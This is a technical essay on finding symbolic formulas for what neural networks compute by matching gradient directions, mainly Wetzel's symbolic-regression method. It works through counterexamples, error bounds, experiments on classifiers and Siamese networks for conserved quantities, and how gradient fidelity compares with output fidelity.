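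Some formulas can be checked by hand. One of Wetzel's decision formulas, exp(x1 − x2) − πx3, has partial derivative −π with respect to x3, so its gradient is never zero. The values of x1, x2 and g determine x3, and on any box the pairs (x1, x2) that keep x3 inside the box form a convex set. A straight line between two such pairs therefore gives a smooth path within the level set, and the corrected theorem applies. By contrast, the level sets of another of his formulas, x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2², are hyperbolas with two branches, unless the range of the data excludes one of them.

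The converse always holds locally. Any input where ∇g is not zero has a neighbourhood small enough that the level sets of g inside it are connected, and f = φ(g) there for some function φ. This is the standard calculus result on functional dependence. The counterexamples arise because the functions φ from different neighbourhoods may not combine into a single function.

#### Points where the gradient is zero

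φ exists even if ∇g is zero somewhere, because the smooth paths alone make f constant on each level set. Requiring ∇g to be nonzero constrains the slope of φ. Take g = x1² + 2x2² on the region where g < 3, which includes the origin. Both g² and g^(3/4) are continuously differentiable and have the same gradient direction as g everywhere except at the origin, where all three gradients are zero. But the slope of φ at 0 is zero for g² and infinite for g^(3/4). The second example contradicts Wetzel's theorem, which states that φ is continuously differentiable, even though all the level sets here are connected.

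Zero gradients are also why the paths must be smooth. In *A function not constant on a connected set of critical points*, Whitney (1935) constructed a continuously differentiable function on the plane whose gradient is zero everywhere on a certain curve but whose value changes along it. This would be impossible on a smooth curve, but Whitney's is a fractal. *Constructing Whitney sets via IFS with condensation* (2021) gives its dimension as log 4/log 3, or about 1.26, whereas a smooth curve has dimension 1. Whitney's curve is infinitely long, and changes too small to show up in the gradient can add up along it.

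If D were this curve and g were constant, both gradients would be zero at every input, so f and g would pass Wetzel's test. The curve is compact and simply connected, yet f would not be a function of g. *Constructing Whitney sets via IFS with condensation* also cites a theorem that Whyburn proved in 1929, which rules this out if any two points of the set can be joined within it by an arc of finite length. Smooth paths have finite length, so the corrected theorem still holds. According to *Calculus, fractals, and analysis on metric spaces* (2010), a function on the plane with continuous second derivatives also cannot behave like Whitney's. A finite network of standard units doesn't produce such curves, so the example affects how the theorem should be stated but hardly affects its use.

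### Data in separate clusters

Real data sets are finite lists of points with no paths between them, so the theorem can apply only if D is a region around the data in which the directions agree. That region may be in several pieces. Wetzel acknowledges that categorical data and images may not form a simply connected set. He suggests that his theorem still provides a good approximation, but the error can be large when the data form separate clusters.

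Suppose the inputs form two clusters, and the network's logit f is g − 1 in one and g − 3 in the other. The gradients of f and g are identical in both clusters, but an input with g = 2 has a logit of 1 in the first and −1 in the second, so its predicted class depends on its cluster. Someone who applied the first cluster's threshold on g to every input would misclassify those in the second cluster with g between 1 and 3.

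*Connectedness and partial differentiation*, a teaching note, states that a function whose gradient is zero throughout a connected open set is constant there, but on a disconnected set it can have a different constant on each piece. So if f and g have equal gradients, f − g can be a different constant in each cluster. If only the directions of the gradients are equal, each cluster can have its own outer function, provided the level sets within the cluster are connected. If they aren't, a single cluster may need several outer functions.

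When the clusters cover different ranges of g, a single φ exists, but it may not be increasing. For example, let f = g + 2 in a cluster where g runs from 0 to 1, and f = g in a cluster where g runs from 2 to 3. The slope of φ is 1 wherever φ is defined, but an output of 2.5 could come from g = 0.5 or g = 2.5, so the network's output does not determine g.

A yes-or-no input has a similar effect. If x3 is always 0 or 1, the data lie on two parallel sheets, and matching the partial derivatives for the other inputs gives one outer function per sheet. The network also has a partial derivative with respect to x3, but at x3 = 0 it describes the effect of raising x3 to, say, 0.01, a value that never occurs in the data.

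Gradients from the gap between clusters can reveal a mismatch. In the example with the two thresholds, suppose a path leads from one cluster to the other along the level set g = 2. The logit falls from 1 to −1 along this path, so somewhere on it the logit's gradient is not parallel to that of g. Wetzel's algorithm has an optional step that adds unlabelled inputs, which could include inputs from the gap, though he did not use it in his experiments. But the network had no training data in the gap, so a search that requires agreement there may reject a formula that correctly describes how the network treats real inputs.

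A simpler check is to plot f against g, with a different colour for each cluster. If f = φ(g), all the points lie on one curve. For the first counterexample, the plot would show two straight lines from the origin, with slopes 1 and 2. Wetzel obtained a single curve in his first experiment, and this curve is stronger evidence than the theorem is that the network depended only on x1² + 2x2².

### What approximate agreement bounds

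The gradients of a trained network never match those of a formula exactly, so one needs to know how much a small mismatch matters. Let θ be the angle between ∇f and ∇g at an input. The part of ∇f that lies along the level set of g has length |∇f| sin θ, and it measures how fast f changes while g stays the same. Let J be the average of |∇f|² sin² θ over the inputs. Bigoni and colleagues prove that, for some function φ,

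average of (f − φ(g))² ≤ C · J

The number C is a Poincaré constant, which limits how much a function can vary over a set, given the average of its squared slope there. Here the sets are the level sets of g, and C must be large enough for all of them. For a straight segment of length L with evenly spread inputs, the constant is L²/π². The same slope produces more variation on a longer segment, so C grows with the length of the level sets.

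A surrogate can therefore be useless even when the cosine similarity is high. Let f = x2 + 0.1x1 and g = x2. The cosine similarity is 0.995 at every input, and J is 0.01. If both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best φ leaves a mean squared error of 0.0008, and g accounts for 99% of the variance of f. If x1 instead runs from 0 to 100, the cosine and J are unchanged, but the error is 8.3 and g accounts for only 1% of the variance. The bound also rises, from 0.001 to 10.1. Rescaling x1 to run from 0 to 1 would reveal the problem, because f would become x2 + 10x1 and the cosine would drop to 0.0995.

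Wetzel's search minimises a different quantity, the average of 2 − 2 cos θ, which ignores the lengths of the gradients. Because sin² θ is never larger than 2 − 2 cos θ, J is at most M² times Wetzel's loss if the gradient of f is nowhere longer than M. The mean squared error is then at most C · M² times that loss. A low loss therefore guarantees little if the network is very steep in places, since the mismatches may be concentrated there.

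If the level sets are disconnected, C can be infinite, and the bound then places no limit on the error. In the first counterexample J is zero, but the best outer function, φ(t) = 1.5t, leaves a mean squared error of 0.8, a fifth of the variance of f. In *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates*, Pasco and Nouy (2026) point out that the usual choices for g, such as polynomials, don't guarantee connected level sets, and that researchers who use them essentially ignore C.

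For linear surrogates, C is often known. For example, it is 1 if the inputs are independent standard normal variables. For nonlinear surrogates, even showing that C is finite is a serious challenge, according to *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction* (Nouy and Pasco, 2025). Building g from a smoothly reversible map helps keep the level sets connected, but it doesn't give a value for C.

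Even a finite bound limits only the average error, so f and φ(g) may be far apart at rare inputs. The bound also allows φ to rise and fall, because reversing one gradient does not change sin² θ.

Bigoni and colleagues report good results with polynomials even though they do not check the level sets. They do not need a value for C because they fit φ in a second step, by regressing the outputs of f on g, with cross-validation to guard against overfitting. The error of that fit on fresh inputs directly estimates the quantity that the bound only limits, and it is large if the level sets are broken into pieces and f takes different values on the pieces.

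## How can a formula be found by matching gradient directions?

If a network's logit is f = φ(g) and φ is increasing, one can look for g by generating formulas and keeping those whose gradients point in the same direction as the network's. Wetzel's algorithm does this in three steps:

1. Train a network to sort inputs into two classes, then remove the final sigmoid so that the output is the logit f.
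2. Discard every input for which F lies outside the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999. At each remaining input, compute the gradient of f with respect to the inputs and divide it by its length.
3. Search for a formula whose own gradients, also divided by their lengths, come as close as possible to the network's.

The third step needs only a list of inputs and a unit vector for each. The labels are no longer needed, so one can add any number of new inputs to the list by computing the network's gradient at each.

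The search represents each formula as a tree. Each operation is a node with the quantities it combines below it, and the branches end in nodes for input variables or constants. Without a squaring operation, x1² + 2x2² becomes x1 × x1 + 2 × x2 × x2, which has nine nodes. A genetic algorithm starts with random trees, alters them by changing operations or swapping branches, and keeps the ones that score best. Wetzel used PySR, an open-source program that also simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants during the search (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, *SymTorch*, 2026).

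PySR normally compares a formula's values with a list of target numbers. Wetzel modified it to differentiate each expression tree, divide the gradient by its length and compare the result with the network's unit gradient vector. Because the tree represents g itself, no integration is needed to recover the formula.

### The loss

Let u be the network's unit gradient at some input, v the formula's, and θ the angle between them. The squared distance between the two vectors is

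|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u · v = 2 − 2 cos θ

because both have length 1. The loss is the average of this over all the inputs. It is 0 if the directions agree everywhere, 2 if they are always at right angles, and 4 if they are always opposed. For small angles it is about θ², with θ in radians, so a loss of 0.001 corresponds to an error of roughly 1.8 degrees.

A constant has no gradient direction, so the algorithm leaves its gradient at zero, which gives a loss of |u|² = 1. This is lower than the loss of a formula whose gradients are at right angles to the network's, and much lower than the loss of −g, which is 4 even though −g has the right level sets.

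### Choosing a formula from the list

A longer formula can nearly always match the gradients a little better, so the search returns a list of formulas, called a Pareto front. A formula is on the front if no other formula found is both shorter and more accurate.

As an example, the table gives the loss of a few formulas when g = x1² + 2x2² replaces the network and the inputs are spread evenly over a square centred on the origin.

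| Formula | Nodes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| any constant | 1 | 1 |
| x2² | 3 | 0.42 |
| x1² + x2² | 7 | 0.064 |
| x1² + 2x2² | 9 | 0 |

With a real network, the last loss would be above zero. If the network's gradients were off by 2 degrees everywhere, the loss would be about 0.001, and even longer formulas would reduce it slightly by fitting the network's errors.

Wetzel writes that in most of his experiments the correct formula was at the steepest step of the front, and Patel and Wetzel often found the same. Whether this rule of thumb works depends on how you measure steepness. In the table, the loss drops most per node from a constant to x2², which is the wrong place to stop. It drops most in proportion at the last step, where two more nodes would cut it from 0.064 to about 0.001. The rule makes sense when steepness is measured as a ratio, as it is when the front is plotted on a logarithmic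 scale.

The rule has also had little real testing. For each experiment, Patel and Wetzel report the formula on the front that most closely matches the known answer, and Wetzel likewise refers to the closest match. These results show that the right formula is on the front, which is necessary for a discovery, but not how often someone who didn't know the answer would have picked it.

### Six rules and what the search made of them

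Wetzel tested the method on classifiers whose rules he had chosen. For each rule, he drew 10,000 points evenly from a range that included the boundary, added 1% noise, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ELU units, keeping a fifth of the points for validation. An ELU unit returns its input x if x is positive and eˣ − 1 otherwise, so its output has no corner at zero. To discourage the network from memorising noise, he switched off a random 20% of the units at each training step and penalised large weights. The formulas could have up to 30 nodes and contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials.

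For comparison, he ran the formula search directly on the labels, without a network. Here the loss was max(0, 1 − yT(x)), where T is the formula and y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other.

| | Rule | Formula found from gradients | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1² + 2x2² > 1 | x1² + 2x2² | succeeded |
| 2 | x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2² > 5 | 0.712x1 + x2 | failed |
| 3 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) > 1 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) | succeeded |
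| 4 | exp(x1 − x2) − πx3 > 1 | exp(x1 − x2) − 3.125x3 | succeeded |
| 5 | x1 exp(−(x2² + x3²)/2) > 1/5 | x1 exp(−0.479(x2² + x3²)) | failed |
| 6 | x1x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) > 1 | x1x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) | failed |

(A seventh experiment, in which either of two quantities would explain the labels, concerns whether matching outputs is enough.)

The fourth formula is the search result divided by 0.32, which changes only its scale. Wetzel says he also squared it, but the formula he prints is not a square. In the fifth experiment, the constant is 0.479 instead of 0.5. The correct form lay on a very flat part of the front, so the steepest step would not have led to it.

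Wetzel counts four of the six experiments in which matching gradients gave the exact form of the rule and two in which it gave a very good approximation, while the direct search found the rule in three. Matching gradients therefore gave one more exact form than the direct search, and the rest of its advantage depends on how one judges experiments 2 and 6.

Still, there are good reasons to expect gradient matching to have some advantage over the direct search. The direct search's loss is zero for every point that the formula already places on the right side with a margin of at least 1, so most points soon stop providing information. In gradient matching, every retained point contributes a whole vector to the loss instead of a yes or no. The network has also averaged out much of the noise in the labels. Finally, the direct search must use nodes to represent the threshold, which does not affect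 the gradients, although it recovers the threshold when it succeeds.

#### A linear formula for a quadratic rule

In experiment 2, the search returned a linear formula for the quadratic x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2². Wetzel prints it as −0.712x1 + x2, but this must be a misprint, because he squares and rescales it to get x1² + 2.81x1x2 + 1.97x2², which requires a plus sign.

The gradient of the quadratic is (2x1 + 3x2, 3x1 + 4x2). If both inputs are positive, its angle to the x1 axis is between 53.1 and 56.3 degrees. The gradient of 0.712x1 + x2 is at about 54.5 degrees everywhere, so for positive inputs the two gradients are within 1.8 degrees of each other and the loss is below 0.001. When both inputs are negative, the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so the loss is close to 4. The search would very likely not have returned this formula if the data had included many such inputs.

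Wetzel considers the result a very good approximation because squaring is allowed as an outer function for positive values. But no outer function makes the match exact, because a linear formula has straight lines as level sets, while the quadratic has hyperbolas. The quadratic equals (x1 + 1.5x2)² − x2²/4, so without the last term it would be a function of a linear formula.

That term makes little difference on positive inputs. The linear formula, 0.712x1 + x2, varies by less than 2% along the boundary where the quadratic equals 5, so a threshold on it yields almost the same classes. The correct formula was short enough to find, with only nine nodes when written as (x1 + x2)(x1 + 2x2), against five for the linear one. But telling the two apart would have required the network's gradients to be accurate to within a degree or two. Training on the labels does little to make them that accurate,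 and the network's logit may have been closer to a function of the linear formula than of the quadratic.

#### A difference in place of a quotient

In experiment 6, let N = x1x2 and D = (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)². The rule is N/D > 1, and the search returned N − D. Since D is positive, N/D exceeds 1 exactly when N − D exceeds 0, so both formulas define the same classes. Their gradients are

∇(N/D) = (D∇N − N∇D)/D² and ∇(N − D) = ∇N − ∇D

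On the boundary, N equals D, so the gradient of the quotient is (∇N − ∇D)/D, which has the same direction as the gradient of the difference. Away from the boundary, the quotient's gradient weights ∇N and ∇D unequally, and the two directions diverge. At x = (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), where N = 2 and D = 1, the gradient of the quotient is proportional to (1, 2, −4, 4, 0, 0) and that of the difference to (1, 2, −2, 2, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.957, an angle of 17 degrees. At (5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), where N = 10 and D = 1, the cosine similarity is 0.622, an angle of about 52 degrees.

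More generally, if two functions define the same boundary, are positive on the same side of it and have nonzero gradients on it, their gradients point in the same direction there, because both are perpendicular to the boundary and point to the positive side. Agreement on the boundary therefore can't show which function a network has learned, only that it classifies correctly. Gradients can distinguish N/D from N − D only at inputs away from the boundary, where the labels don't determine whether the network follows N/D, N − D or another function.

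Wetzel says the search failed to learn the division, and suggests that it found a Taylor approximation, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x, and dropped the leftover constants because they don't affect gradients. If N = 1 + a and D = 1 + b with a and b small, N/D is about 1 + a − b, which is N − D + 1. This approximation holds only where N and D are both close to 1, but the directions agree along the whole boundary, including where N and D are both 10.

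An approximation is usually on the front because it is shorter than the formula it approximates, but N − D and N/D both have 19 nodes. They differ only in the operation at the top of the tree. Genetic algorithms routinely make changes of this kind, so the search probably tried N/D and kept N − D because it matched the network's gradients better.

It is therefore more likely that the network itself had learned something closer to N − D. This would not be surprising, because N/D grows without limit as D approaches zero, and a network with penalties on large weights is poorly suited to reproducing such a spike. If the network did learn something closer to N − D, the search gave the right answer and should not be judged against the rule behind the labels. Computing the loss of N/D on the same gradients would test this explanation, as would plotting the logit against each formula.

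#### Describing the boundary or the logit

The gradients of correct classifiers point in the same direction on the boundary, so what a gradient search can find depends on the choice of inputs. If the inputs are very close to the boundary, the search will accept any formula that has the right boundary, but if they are further away, the formula must also match how the logit behaves there. Wetzel's limits on F are wide, so his searches had to find formulas that matched both the boundary and the logit's behavior away from it.

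A method that matches values can benefit from sampling near the decision boundary. *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) fits a formula to the values of each layer of a network. For classifiers, it draws random points and keeps those where the class probabilities are most nearly equal, so that the formulas reproduce the decision boundary. If the method matched gradients instead, this selection would remove the evidence that distinguishes N/D from N − D.

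In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) compared formulas for the boundary with formulas for the logit. Their network classifies snapshots of atoms on a grid, each atom measured as up or down, by phase of matter. It first reduces each snapshot to a few numbers with a known physical meaning. The researchers cite Wetzel's paper but fit their formulas to the network's values or predicted classes, not to its gradients.

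In one of Cybiński and colleagues' data sets, the network needed only a single number, which depends on the average direction of the atoms. PySR found several formulas for the logit that classified equally well but explained between 50% and nearly 100% of the logit's variance. The researchers then made three kinds of artificial snapshot unlike the training data. On one kind, the formulas explained only 56% to 85% of the variance. A formula fitted to the boundary alone gave the same class as the network for every artificial snapshot.

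They conclude that a description of the boundary is more robust than one of the logit, but the two fits were tested differently. A boundary formula only had to put each input on the right side of a threshold, while a logit formula had to predict exact values. The comparison does show that formulas can give the same classes but very different logits, as N/D and N − D do.

In another data set, the network used three numbers. A quadratic formula in these numbers reproduced 99.84% of the network's classifications on snapshots held back from the fit. A boundary formula like this may be enough to explain a network's decisions, but it does not establish what the network computes on either side of the boundary.

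### Recovering quantities that stay constant

Patel and Wetzel applied the gradient search to Siamese networks, whose training data do not include the values of the quantity to be found. Each training example consists of an anchor A, a related input P and an unrelated input N. With d for the squared distance between two outputs, the loss is

max(d(f(A), f(P)) − d(f(A), f(N)) + α, 0)

where α is a positive constant. The loss is zero once the unrelated input is farther from the anchor than the related one by at least α. The easiest way to achieve this is to compute something that related inputs have in common.

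For matrices, Patel and Wetzel obtained P from A by a similarity transformation, MAM⁻¹, which expresses the same linear map in other coordinates and preserves the trace and determinant. For moving particles, A and P were measurements from one trajectory and N came from another. For events in spacetime, they used Lorentz transformations, which convert between the measurements of observers in relative motion. Each network had a single output neuron, and they searched for a formula whose gradients point in the same directions as that neuron's.

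| Inputs | Number of inputs | Known quantity | Formula retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrix | 4 | trace, A11 + A22 | (A11 + A22)/(−0.878) |
| 2 × 2 matrix, trace held fixed | 4 | determinant, A11A22 − A12A21 | A12A21 − A11A22 |
| 3 × 3 matrix | 9 | trace | A11 + A22 + A33 |
| 3 × 3 antisymmetric matrix | 9 | A12² + A13² + A23² | A12A21 + A13A31 + A23A32 |
| 4 × 4 matrix | 16 | trace | A11 + A22 + A33 + A44 |
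| electric and magnetic fields | 6 | E1B1 + E2B2 + E3B3 | the same |
| particle in potential x²/2 | 2 | energy, v²/2 + x²/2 | v² + x² |
| particle in potential sin(x) | 2 | energy, v²/2 + sin(x) | v² + 2 sin(x) |
| particle in potential x²/2 + x⁴/4 | 2 | energy, v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| particle in potential x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | 2 | energy, v²/2 + x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
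| particle moving in a plane | 4 | angular momentum, x1v2 − x2v1 | x2v1 − x1v2 |
| event in spacetime | 4 | interval, t² − x1² − x2² − x3² | x1² + x2² + x3² − t² |

All twelve formulas are right or very nearly right, apart from scale and five reversed signs. The antisymmetric formula is one of those five, because A21 equals −A12 in an antisymmetric matrix. The constant 1.684 absorbs a factor of 2, since 2 exp(x + 1) = exp(x + 1.693).

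Some networks at first learned a polynomial approximation to the desired quantity, and Patel and Wetzel corrected this by drawing the training inputs from a wider range. The search can also return an approximation. For the potential x²/2 + x⁴/4, the front included a formula with exp(x²) in place of x² + x⁴/2. Their derivatives differ by less than 3% at x = 0.5, but at x = 1.5 one is nearly three times the other. A wide range of inputs separates such candidates, but a researcher who doesn't know the answer may not notice that the range is too narrow.

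#### When several quantities are constant

A similarity transformation preserves both the trace and the determinant, so a Siamese network could learn either one or a mixture of the two. Patel and Wetzel found that it tended to learn the trace. To obtain the determinant, they built examples in which A, P and N all had the same trace, so the trace couldn't distinguish them. One can repeat this, holding each quantity constant after finding it, until no more turn up.

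This trick leaves part of the gradient undetermined. If the three matrices in every example have the same trace, adding any function of the trace to f changes f(A), f(P) and f(N) by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. The network's gradient can therefore contain an arbitrary multiple of the trace's gradient. The search found the determinant without any such addition because of how the network happened to train. To be safe, one could remove the component along the fixed quantity's gradient from both gradients before comparing their directions.

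Other experiments had more than one invariant quantity, and the training did not specify which one the network should learn. The particle moving in a plane conserves energy as well as angular momentum, and Lorentz transformations preserve |B|² − |E|² as well as the product in the table. Each time, the network learned one quantity that a short formula can express. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes another approach, in which researchers design loss functions so that a network can learn several independent conserved quantities at once.

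#### Terms that the sampled gradients miss

The antisymmetric matrices show how a formula can match every sampled gradient and still be incomplete. For a general 3 × 3 matrix the preserved quantity is

A11A22 + A22A33 + A11A33 − A12A21 − A23A32 − A13A31

In an antisymmetric matrix, the diagonal entries are zero and each remaining entry is the negative of its mirror image, so the expression reduces to A12² + A13² + A23². But the transformed matrices P were generally not antisymmetric, and the network had to use their diagonal entries to recognise them.

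Patel and Wetzel collected gradients only at the anchors, which were antisymmetric. The derivative of A11A22 with respect to A11 is A22, which is zero at every anchor, and the derivatives of the other two diagonal products are also zero there. These three terms therefore contribute nothing to the sampled gradients, and the retrieved formula lacks them. The formula is correct for antisymmetric matrices, as intended, but it doesn't fully describe what the network computes on its training inputs.

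### The same idea in AI Feynman 2.0

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, had already used normalised gradients to detect the form f = φ(g). Their program looks for formulas that fit tables of data, and a neural network is only a tool along the way. (In his references, Wetzel lists the first version of AI Feynman but not this one.)

The program trains a network on the data and computes its gradients. It then tries formulas in order of increasing length, looking for a g whose unit gradient matches the network's. If it finds one, it replaces all the inputs in the table with the single number g(x) and searches for φ as a formula in one variable. One of the test formulas was (x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4). Its gradient has the same direction as that of x⁴ + y⁴, so the program can find x⁴ + y⁴ first and then only has to find the fourth root.

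Wetzel recommends the same two steps for networks that predict numbers instead of classes. In his example, the formula is a/(exp(bx1 + c sin(dx2)) + 1). Matching gradient directions would yield x1 + (c/b) sin(dx2), and an ordinary search in one variable would then find the rest of the formula.

Udrescu and colleagues base their score on 1 − |cos θ|, so g and −g score the same and reversed signs are not a problem. But g can also score well when φ rises in some places and falls in others. This does no harm in their program, because the next step determines φ, though it would matter to someone who stopped at g.

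The program also uses gradients to test whether a suitable g exists before searching for it. Suppose x1 and x2 affect f only through some g(x1, x2), while a third input x3 enters separately, as in f = (x1² + 2x2²)x3. The partial derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 2x1x3 and 4x2x3. Changing x3 rescales this pair or flips its sign, but does not otherwise change its direction. The program therefore holds x1 and x2 fixed, varies the other inputs and measures how much the direction changes. If it hardly changes, a search for g is worthwhile.

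With up to two hours for each problem, the new version of AI Feynman by Udrescu and colleagues solved all twelve formulas in a new test set, while the first version solved five. It also solved four of the seventeen problems that the first version had failed to solve. This is good evidence that the program works as a whole, but little evidence about the test for f = φ(g), since Udrescu and colleagues mark only three of these sixteen formulas as having that form. The program solved most of the others with related tests, many of which also use gradients.

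### How far the method reaches

All these experiments have few inputs. Wetzel's have two to six, and Patel and Wetzel go up to 16, but the formula they recovered there is a sum of four entries. The number of possible formulas grows very fast. With two inputs, constants and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 870,000 different trees of nine nodes, the size of x1² + 2x2². With six inputs, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ trees of 19 nodes, the size of N − D. Many of these are equivalent, and a genetic algorithm examines only a tiny fraction of them, but that fraction has to include a good one. The search is far from able to handle an image with thousands of pixels unless it starts from a layer that has already condensed the image into a few numbers.

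The search also needs the right operations on its list. Without sine, it could only approximate the third rule in Wetzel's table. For physics, he suggests narrowing the search by rejecting formulas that add quantities with different units.

The choice of unit in the network also matters for matching gradients. A ReLU unit returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of such units is linear within each of many small regions, so its gradient is constant in each region and jumps at the borders, even where the gradient of g changes smoothly. Wetzel compared several kinds of unit and found that ELU gave the cleanest gradients. Udrescu and colleagues also warn against ReLU for one of their derivative tests. Wetzel advises against tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, because its gradients become very small, but Udrescu and colleagues used it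 in all four hidden layers of their networks. Smoothness seems to be essential, but the case against tanh is weaker than the case against ReLU.

The method describes one neuron at a time. If a network spreads a quantity over several neurons, the gradient of any one of them may not match a readable formula, so Wetzel considers the method most useful for narrow layers. Every experiment also began with a quantity that has a short formula. When none exists, the front would probably fall gradually with no step that stands out, but the experiments didn't test this.

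The library that Tan and colleagues released in 2026 also uses PySR to turn parts of networks into formulas, but it compares output values. It records a component's inputs and outputs, fits a formula to each output, and can replace the component with the formulas and continue training the rest of the network. This replacement requires matching the output values because the layers that follow need inputs on a particular scale. A formula found from gradient directions could replace the component only after someone also fitted φ.

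## Does a surrogate that matches the outputs also match the gradients?

A surrogate can match a network's outputs almost perfectly without matching its gradients. Suppose a network computes f = x1 + 0.01 sin(1000x2) and the surrogate is g = x1. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, and if the inputs vary evenly from 0 to 1, g explains 99.94% of the variance of f. The gradient of g is (1, 0) everywhere, while the gradient of f is (1, 10 cos(1000x2)). At x2 = 0 this is (1, 10), so the cosine similarity is 1/√101, or about 0.10, and the gradients are 84 degrees apart. Across all inputs, the average cosine similarity is 0.23, and at half of them it is below 0.14.

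Unless a surrogate's outputs are identical to the network's, their gradients can be arbitrarily far apart, however close the outputs are. If the difference between the outputs is a wave of height a and frequency k, the outputs differ by at most a, but the gradients differ by up to ak. Halving a and quadrupling k halves the mismatch in outputs and doubles the mismatch in gradients.

Decision trees are an extreme case. A tree that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 50 leaves of width 0.02 can match x1 to within 0.01 on that interval. But its output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient there is zero and has no direction to compare.

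Close outputs imply close gradients if neither function bends sharply. Let h = f − g, and suppose that h is at most ε in size and its second derivative in any direction is at most M in size. Comparing the values of h a distance t ahead of an input and t behind it shows that the slope of h is at most ε/t + Mt/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives √(2εM). If ε is 0.01 and M is 2, the slope is at most 0.2. The gradient of f is then within 12 degrees of the surrogate's gradient if the latter has length 1. In the wave example, M is 10,000, so the bound is 14, which allows the actual slope of 10.

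Without such a smoothness assumption, the outputs at the data points don't constrain the gradients there. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of outputs and gradients at those inputs, there is a ReLU network with those outputs and gradients.

g can describe f well even where their gradients differ. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises f by 0.1, whereas no change in x2 can move f by more than 0.02, so x1 matters more for changes of this size, as g implies. But for a change of 0.0001 starting from x2 = 0, changing x2 moves f ten times as much as changing x1.

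### Data that fill only part of the input space

The second cause of mismatched gradients can arise even when both functions are smooth and their outputs on the data are identical. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, and their readings x1 and x2 are always equal. Then x1, x2 and their average have the same value at every data point, and so do the last two functions in the table.

| Function | Gradient | Part along the data | Part at right angles to the data |
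|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| x1 + 100(x1 − x2) | (101, −100) | (0.5, 0.5) | (100.5, −100.5) |
| x1 − 100(x1 − x2) | (−99, 100) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−99.5, 99.5) |

The gradients of x1 and x2 are at right angles, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the gradient of the average. The last two gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.99995.

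All five functions have the same outputs on the data, so they change at the same rate along every path through the data, and their gradients have the same component in every direction in which the data extend. The gradients can differ by any amount in directions in which the data do not vary. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional input space, the outputs determine k components of the gradient and leave the other d − k free.

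With images, k may be far smaller than d, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an image classifier's gradient lies along the surface of realistic images. They projected the gradient onto the surface and divided the projection's length by the gradient's full length. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(k/d). They trained a network to generate 1,024-pixel handwritten digits from ten numbers so that they would know the surface exactly. For these images, a random vector's fraction is about 0.1.

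On all six data sets, the average fraction of the gradient that lay along the surface was above chance, but lower than for three explanation methods that process the gradient further. A network could classify new images accurately without its gradient aligning with the surface. In ordinary training, the alignment worsened as the network fitted the labels more closely, but training on images altered to mislead the network improved the alignment.

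Suppose a surrogate matches the network's logit exactly on the surface, and the fraction is 0.3 for both functions. If the remaining parts of the two gradients are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the gradients is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The surrogate would have perfect fidelity on every realistic image, but its gradients would be about 85 degrees from the network's.

One could project both gradients onto the surface before comparing them, keeping only the directions in which the data vary. Whether this is sensible depends on the purpose of the explanation. In the temperature example, all five functions would have the same projected gradient. But if the first sensor failed and read zero, the function x1 would return zero, x2 would still return the true temperature, and the average would return half of it. Someone who wants to predict the effect of such a failure needs the part of the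 gradient that the projection removes.

### Two products that separate the same classes

In Wetzel's seventh experiment, a network could similarly separate two classes in more than one way. It had four inputs, and the products x1x2 and x3x4 were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other. No point had one product above 1 and the other below, so the network could tell the classes apart by comparing either product with 1 or their sum with 2.

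The formula Wetzel fitted to the labels used only x1x2, but his search over gradient directions returned x1x2 + x3x4 for the network. To check this result, he plotted the logit against each candidate. The logit followed the sum closely, and he describes its correlation with either product alone as very low.

Of the two formulas, only the sum depends on x3 and x4. At (1.5, 1, 1.5, 1) the gradient of x1x2 is (1, 1.5, 0, 0) and the gradient of the sum is (1, 1.5, 1, 1.5), so the cosine is 0.707. If x3 then drops to 0.3, the sum drops from 3 to 1.8 and a classifier based on it changes its answer, while x1x2 stays at 1.5 and a classifier based on x1x2 gives the same answer as before.

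This difference may be typical of redundant inputs. A formula search favours short formulas, and x1x2 has three nodes while the sum has seven. Wetzel's network had a penalty on its squared weights, which tends to spread reliance over redundant inputs. In a linear model of the two temperature sensors, the weights must add up to 1. Their squares add up to 1 if the model uses one sensor, but only 0.5 if it uses both equally.

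Wetzel's experiment shows that two classifiers can learn the same labels from different quantities. He takes it to show that replicating a network's output differs from interpreting the network, but it doesn't show that much, because he fitted the first formula to the labels and not to the network's outputs. If he had fitted a formula to the logit, x1x2 would have done badly, because the logit also rises with x3x4 when x1x2 stays the same. All four inputs varied within each class, so there was no equivalent of the two sensors that always agree, and a smooth formula that matched the logit closely enough would also have had nearly the same gradients. The ambiguity would have returned only if he had fitted a formula to the network's predicted classes.

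### Language models that give the same answers

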